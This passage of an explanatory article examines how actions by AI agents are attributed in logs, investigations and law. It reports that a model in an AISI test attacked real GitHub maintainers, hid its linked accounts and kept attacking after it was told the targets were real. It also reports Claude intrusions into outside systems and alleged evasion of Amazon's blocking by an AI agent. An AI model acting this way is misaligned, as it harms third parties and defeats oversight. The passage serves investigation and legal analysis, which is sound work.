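AISI identified the actor from its own records. On 28 July, its security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor. Within minutes, the team running the test began reading the agent's transcript, where they found the malicious change. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. It informed GitHub, and the two worked together to notify the users the model had contacted. Without transcripts, AISI might have learned that one of its machines used Tor, but not what the agent did on GitHub.

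Linking an account to a particular run was harder than linking it to AISI. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found the messages and reused the accounts. Two comments from one account could therefore have come from separate AISI runs, and only the transcripts could show which run had posted each one.

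### Reading the agent's reasons

AISI's transcripts are more reliable evidence of what the model did than of why it did it. During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the developers as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this belief explained the attack.

Researchers took a summary of the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code, added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. In separate trials, they asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four added statements, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue the run, it attacked in every trial they observed, even with 16 added statements.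 When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

These results make it doubtful that the model made an honest mistake about who was real, though an investigator who read only the original transcript might conclude that it had. Järviniemi and colleagues think the results support "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches a convenient conclusion without weighing the evidence properly. They also found that, across the models they tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people, so in many runs an investigator searching for what the model knew would find nothing.

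The model often took the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds instructions for Claude Code, as proof that the maintainer was an AI agent. This was itself an attribution error, because a human developer who uses Claude Code would have the same file.

Transcripts may also be incomplete. The Record reports that the smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning once appeared to refuse to continue, and the refusal replaced the summary. The October investigators had access to the full reasoning, which most companies using a commercial model wouldn't have.

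### An intrusion that took seven months to find

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a security test. Anthropic's test partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the intrusion only in August.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company identified four similar intrusions. In July, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the intrusions. That search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which staff came across while preparing files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for public network addresses and web addresses narrowed these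 to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

The victim's logs may not last that long. A victim relying only on CloudTrail's built-in 90-day history, for instance, would have lost its January entries by May. Anthropic could still make the connection because it had kept the transcripts, and it notified everyone affected. A small company that runs agents and deletes its traces after a month couldn't have done the same.

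Sometimes a victim does recognise that an agent attacked it. In OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a company reports that an autonomous AI system carried out an entire intrusion in July. TechSpot reports that OpenAI admitted the same month that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This may be the same intrusion. If so, the victim had worked out that the attacker was an AI system, and OpenAI's admission confirmed whose it was.

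### Would an actor field have helped?

| Case | Name in the affected system's records | Best clue to the real actor | What stayed unknown | Would an actor field have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Kiro | Not public | Unnamed sources, and Amazon's remark about AI tools | Whether a person approved the deletion | Yes, to show which software acted |
| Salesloft Drift | Drift's connection user | Tor addresses and unusual user-agent texts | Who the thieves were | No, it would have named Drift |
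| Entra Actor tokens | The impersonated administrator, with Exchange's display name | The mismatch between the two names | Whether anyone had read data | Partly, as a warning sign |
| AISI's test | Accounts the model had created | A Tor alert, then the transcripts | What the model believed about its targets | No |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Not public | A search of stored transcripts | Whether the search missed others | Probably not |

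An actor field, such as the `act` claim, would have been most useful in the Kiro case, where nobody was trying to conceal their identity. If CloudTrail had recorded Kiro next to the engineer's role, and Amazon had published the entry, that would have settled which software acted. People would still have argued about blame, because the field wouldn't have changed the role's permissions or shown whether the engineer approved the command. A saved copy of Kiro's approval request and the answer would have been more useful for deciding who was to blame.

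In the Drift case, the actor field could have misled a hurried reader into taking Drift's name as confirmation that Drift had made the thieves' queries. Tokens tied to a key would have been a better defence, unless the thieves had also taken the keys. In the Entra case, the display name served as an actor field, though it wasn't designed as one. Investigators could search for it, but it identified the service whose token the attacker had misused rather than the attacker.

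The field wouldn't have helped the maintainer in the AISI case. Mythos 5 had created the accounts and was concealing that they belonged together, so it was unlikely to fill in a field that exposed it. AISI could have helped by sending all the test machines' traffic through a relay that recorded each request and the run it came from. This would have given AISI a second record of the agent's actions, written by the relay rather than the agent.

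### Why these cases aren't typical

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, learns enough to describe it, and chooses or is required to publish it. If an agent used an employee's session to delete a record and the company concluded that the employee had done it, no one would report an AI incident. Collections of published cases are therefore likely to omit the attribution failures that matter most.

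AISI and Anthropic also differ from most organisations that run agents because they keep full transcripts, employ people who can interpret them, and have a public reason to disclose what they find. Press interest also distorts the sample. An AWS outage involving an AI agent made headlines, while a similar outage caused by an engineer's script might have stayed in an internal report.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic found four serious intrusions in 481 million transcripts. The rates differ so much because AISI gave models a very hard hacking task with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a wide range of transcripts, most of which showed no sign of an internet connection. Neither rate applies to a sales department that uses an agent like crm-tidy.

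## What an account holder's name proves in law

Because of the Entra flaw, the audit log could have recorded a stranger's changes under an innocent administrator's name. If the company had then sued or dismissed the administrator, a court might have had to decide how much the name proved. The answer would depend on the country, the kind of dispute and what the log was offered to prove.

Suppose Dana also uses office-buyer at home. She tells it to buy two monitors with her own debit card for €600 at most. It buys twenty, and the shop logs this:

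```
14:04:52  principal=dana@example.com  action=place_order  quantity=20
          total=€6,400  software="Chrome"
```

Somebody could cite this line in an argument about any of three legal questions:

- **Who performed the act?** It could have been Dana, a relative at her laptop, a thief, or software that she had started.
- **Was the act authorised?** Dana allowed a purchase, but not this one. The shop may also have rules about who can use its website.
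- **Who bears the loss?** It could fall on Dana, her bank, the shop or the company that makes office-buyer.

Who placed an order, whether the account holder authorized it, and who must pay for it are separate questions. A court could find that software placed an order from Dana's account, that she hadn't allowed it to spend so much, and that she must pay anyway.

### Proving whose act it was

In the United States, the starting point for most contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure worked, so the account name is evidence but has no special status.

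An electronic signature in an employee's name may not prove that the employee signed, as two decisions of the California Court of Appeal show. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a manager stated that the employee had signed, but didn't explain how she knew. The court held that this wasn't enough, and indicated that evidence of a login and password unique to the employee might have helped. In *Bannister v. Marinidence Opco* (2021), the court upheld a ruling against an employer because a manager had the details needed to sign for employees.

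An agent that holds Dana's password creates the same weakness, because nobody can then argue that only she could have logged in. The shop can still succeed by proving that either Dana or her software placed the order, since the official comments on section 9 treat the acts of a person's "electronic agent" as that person's own. The comments give the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. An employer that wants to discipline Dana for deleting a file would usually need to know whether she or the software deleted it.

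The name proves less when other people may have used the account. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced an illegal download to the internet connection of an adult care home and sued the subscriber, who ran the home. Residents and visitors could also use the connection. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that being the subscriber was not enough even to state a claim against him. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2020), however, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. allowed another film company to demand a subscriber's name from an internet provider. The rulings are compatible because an account holder can be a sensible person to ask first even if someone else acted.

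The UK's Post Office Horizon scandal shows how much harm the wrong inference can do. Courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran local branches, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, the High Court in London found that bugs could cause false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, the system's supplier, could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

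During the prosecutions, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could rarely produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

Horizon involved no AI agent, but a company that blamed Dana for a deletion would have similar control over the evidence. A fair hearing would require the company to disclose which programs and administrators could act through her account, and to hand over the agent's traces. A behavioural detector couldn't replace that disclosure, because the published tests included so few people.

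### Contracts that no person read

Under section 14 of UETA, a contract can form between two electronic agents, or between an electronic agent and a person, even if no human knew of or reviewed the software's actions. UETA defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting an action or responding to one without a person's review, which seems to describe office-buyer. Dana therefore can't get out of the order merely because she never saw the basket.

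She also can't easily argue that office-buyer exceeded its authority, as she might about an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be an agent in the legal sense. On this view, office-buyer wasn't a separate party that could exceed its authority.

Section 14 leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary contract law, so Dana could still argue that the order was a mistake and that the shop knew or should have known it. Under UETA's comments, courts could adapt the definition of an electronic agent if programs that act autonomously appeared. No court appears to have decided whether a language model that chooses its own steps requires a different rule.

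The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in July 2024, has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under its attribution rule, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was. If they haven't agreed on one, the law attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. That person can't deny that the action was theirs just because the result was unexpected.

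The Model Law also offers countries a rule on surprising results. Under it, the shop couldn't rely on the order if Dana couldn't reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or ought to have known, that she didn't expect it. Dana would probably lose this argument over twenty monitors, because a small business might order that many. An order for twenty thousand from a private customer would be much easier to challenge.

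Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court ruled that the reversal breached the contract. Because the program followed fixed rules, the majority examined what its programmer had known or believed to decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a known mistake. That test fits office-buyer poorly, because its programmer didn't choose how the model would respond to a particular web page.

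### Who pays when an agent overspends

Flanagan asks who is responsible if a person's agent books a trip that costs more than the person allowed. The answer depends partly on where the person banks, because payment law has its own rules for dividing the loss between customers and banks.

In the EU, when a customer denies authorising a payment, article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of a card or other payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the payment was unauthorised, article 73 generally requires a refund by the end of the next business day.

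The EU plans to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, on which Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. Article 55 of the European Commission's 2023 proposal repeated the evidence rule. PSD2, as each member state has enacted it, governs payments until the new regulation applies.

Dana's difficulty is that she chose the software that used her card. Under article 64, a payment is authorised only if the customer consents to it in the form agreed with the bank. Dana can argue that she consented to €600 at most. The bank can reply that it did not know about this limit and that she consented by giving office-buyer the card. It might also argue that sharing her card details was grossly negligent, which would make her liable for the whole loss. No EU court appears to have decided how these arguments apply to an AI agent.

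The best evidence may come from the payment's authentication step. For most online payments, EU law requires an authentication code tied to the exact amount and recipient. If Dana approved €6,400 on her phone, she would have trouble denying consent. The code would be much weaker evidence of her consent if the agent could approve payments itself.

In the United States, Regulation E covers consumers' debit cards and bank transfers. The bank again has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, but Dana has less protection because the definition of "unauthorised" is narrower. It excludes transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, this means the consumer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the permission they were given.

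Regulation E was written with people and organisations in mind, not programs. A court could find that Dana made the transfer herself using a tool, or that she gave her card to the company behind office-buyer. She would probably lose against the bank either way. The case is harder if an agent pays a criminal because of instructions hidden in a web page. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or code by fraud, but here the criminal never had either. No court appears to have ruled on this.

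| | EU: PSD2 | US: Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| Is a record that the card was used enough? | Not necessarily | Not by itself; the bank has to prove authorisation |
| What if a person with permission to use the card overspends? | Depends on consent and the customer's negligence | The customer is liable until they withdraw permission by telling the bank |
| What if an AI agent overspends? | Undecided | Undecided, but probably the customer's loss |

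In the United States, Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised.

If a bank refuses to refund Dana, she could still claim against the company that makes office-buyer, subject to its terms. A refund wouldn't prove that she had no contract with the shop. If she bought the monitors as a consumer in the EU, she could avoid most of these problems by returning them, since EU law normally gives online shoppers 14 days after delivery to withdraw from a purchase.

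### Amazon v. Perplexity

A customer may authorise an agent that the website wants to keep out. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in a dispute over such an agent since 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account.

Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October that Perplexity had tried to hide Comet by identifying it as Google Chrome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that, within 24 hours of Amazon putting up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it. Amazon also alleges that a Perplexity executive falsely denied that Comet was "agentic".

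The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that the Assistant was active, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon said such a string would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a reason not to send one.

No court has tried these allegations. Several browsers built on Chrome's open-source code identify themselves as Chrome to make websites work properly, so a browser that does this isn't necessarily hiding an agent. The update would be better evidence of concealment if Amazon could prove that Perplexity released it to defeat the barrier.

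Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's authorisation, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

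Judge Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the ruling relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures had used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission, but the court held it liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's injunction during the appeal.

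Perplexity argued that the only relevant access was by Comet's users, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March. On 4 August, a three-judge panel agreed and vacated the injunction. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), no earlier decision had answered the question.

### Why the court named the user

The decision depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the steps the court relied on:

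1. Comet runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The user asks the Assistant to find an item.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back navigation instructions, which the Assistant follows in the browser.

According to this description, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), accessing a computer means entering it or part of it. The panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions didn't, by themselves, count as entry.

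The Assistant couldn't be the one accessing Amazon either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason, although California's law defines access more broadly.

The panel also found that *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter, because most of the analysis in that case concerned authorisation rather than access. The panel interpreted any ambiguity in the criminal statute against liability, partly because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

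The judges ruled only on access under the CFAA, and only on the facts before them. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their statement that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for harm that don't depend on a contract). In a footnote, they preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

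Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what the ruling meant for users. If they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might sue them for breaking its terms or even under the CFAA. Goldman also expected courts to examine how much an agent's provider does, because at some undefined point the provider could become the legally relevant actor. The August ruling doesn't decide the case of an agent whose browser runs on its provider's servers, which would test this because those servers would contact Amazon directly.

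The ruling also has little bearing on the twenty monitors. It makes the user responsible for entering the website, but not necessarily for everything the software does there. A shop that cited it to prove that Dana approved a €6,400 order would be confusing the first legal question with the second.

### Where the case stands

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

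The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did more than the appeals court believed, the factual basis for the August ruling will be weaker. The appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction, so no court has reached a final decision on Amazon's claims.

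The day before, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. Even if this is true, it wouldn't help Amazon distinguish Muse from the customer in its logs.

### Rules that require a name for each user

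Rules require some organisations to be able to tell users apart, whatever a court would later infer from the log. Most of these rules predate AI agents.

| Rule and where it applies | What it requires | Would a shared agent credential comply? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health providers, insurers and their contractors) | A unique name or number for each user, and a way to record and examine activity | Doubtful if it prevents the organisation from tracking individual users |
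| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (businesses worldwide that handle payment-card data, through their contracts) | A unique ID for each user; logs with the user, event, time and result | Only as a controlled exception for people; separate rules cover software accounts |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (electronic records that US drug regulation requires) | Secure audit trails, and electronic signatures unique to one individual | Not for signatures |
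| EU AI Act (high-risk AI systems in the EU) | Automatic logs of events throughout the system's life | Possibly, because the general rule doesn't require a unique login |

The HIPAA Security Rule defines a user as a "person or entity" with authorised access. It doesn't specify whether an AI agent counts as an entity, and no court appears to have decided. If an agent reads patient files through a nurse's login, the hospital has a unique name in its log but can't use it to tell the nurse's activity from the agent's. A separate identity for each agent, linked to the nurse who assigned the task, would be much easier to defend in an inspection.

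PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a statute. It permits shared accounts for people only when necessary, with a documented reason, management approval and a way to attribute every action to an individual. Similar conditions apply to software accounts that people can also log in to interactively. If svc-sales could reach card data, an engineer's copying its key to a laptop would be hard to reconcile with these rules. A credential broker could help if its log reliably linked each request to a user and an agent.

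Part 11 is stricter about signatures. A person's electronic signature may not be reused by or reassigned to anyone else, and the system must ensure that at least two people would have to work together to use another person's signature. A scientist who stored signing credentials where an agent could use them would undermine that safeguard. The agent could draft a laboratory record and appear in its audit trail, but the scientist would have to sign it. As with a signed commit, the signature would not prove that the scientist had read the record carefully.

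The EU AI Act applies its logging rules only to high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring. Under article 12, these systems must be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 specifically requires logs to identify the people who checked the results only for certain biometric identification systems.

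These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk rules. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A sales agent such as crm-tidy would probably not be high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require its operator to record which run deleted customer 4182.

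### A company for each group of AIs

All these rules depend on identifying a person or organisation behind the software. Arbel and colleagues think that the law will also have to deal with AI agents directly, because people won't be able to supervise everything the agents do. Their paper *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued.

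Each A-corp would have a digital certificate. Its human owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other AIs. A contract or transfer of property would count as the A-corp's act only if it carried the certificate. If office-buyer worked for an A-corp, the shop could trace the monitor order to the A-corp and its owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

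This would achieve what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They expect thick identity to follow from the A-corp's money and computing power. The AIs controlling these resources would want to share them only with AIs with the same goals, because others might waste or steal them. Badly organised A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. Each survivor would behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so the threat of damages could influence it.

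The proposal has a serious weakness as a way of finding out who caused harm. An AI would have a reason to present its certificate when making a contract, which needs legal recognition to work, but not when deleting a file or breaking into a network. In the article's story about the defence contractor's Wi-Fi, the routers accepted default passwords, and an AI running an A-corp could have used them without showing a certificate. Investigators would then need technical evidence, such as network records or the signed audit records that engineers have proposed, to connect the intrusion to the A-corp.

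A certificate could also be stolen or misused by an AI with too much access. It would identify the A-corp formally responsible, much as an OAuth token identifies Dana, but it wouldn't prove that the A-corp's owners wanted the action or that its usual AIs performed it. The law could still make the A-corp pay, as it sometimes makes a cardholder pay for another person's spending. That would decide who should bear the loss, and the certificate would be enough to support the decision even when nobody could establish which AI had acted.
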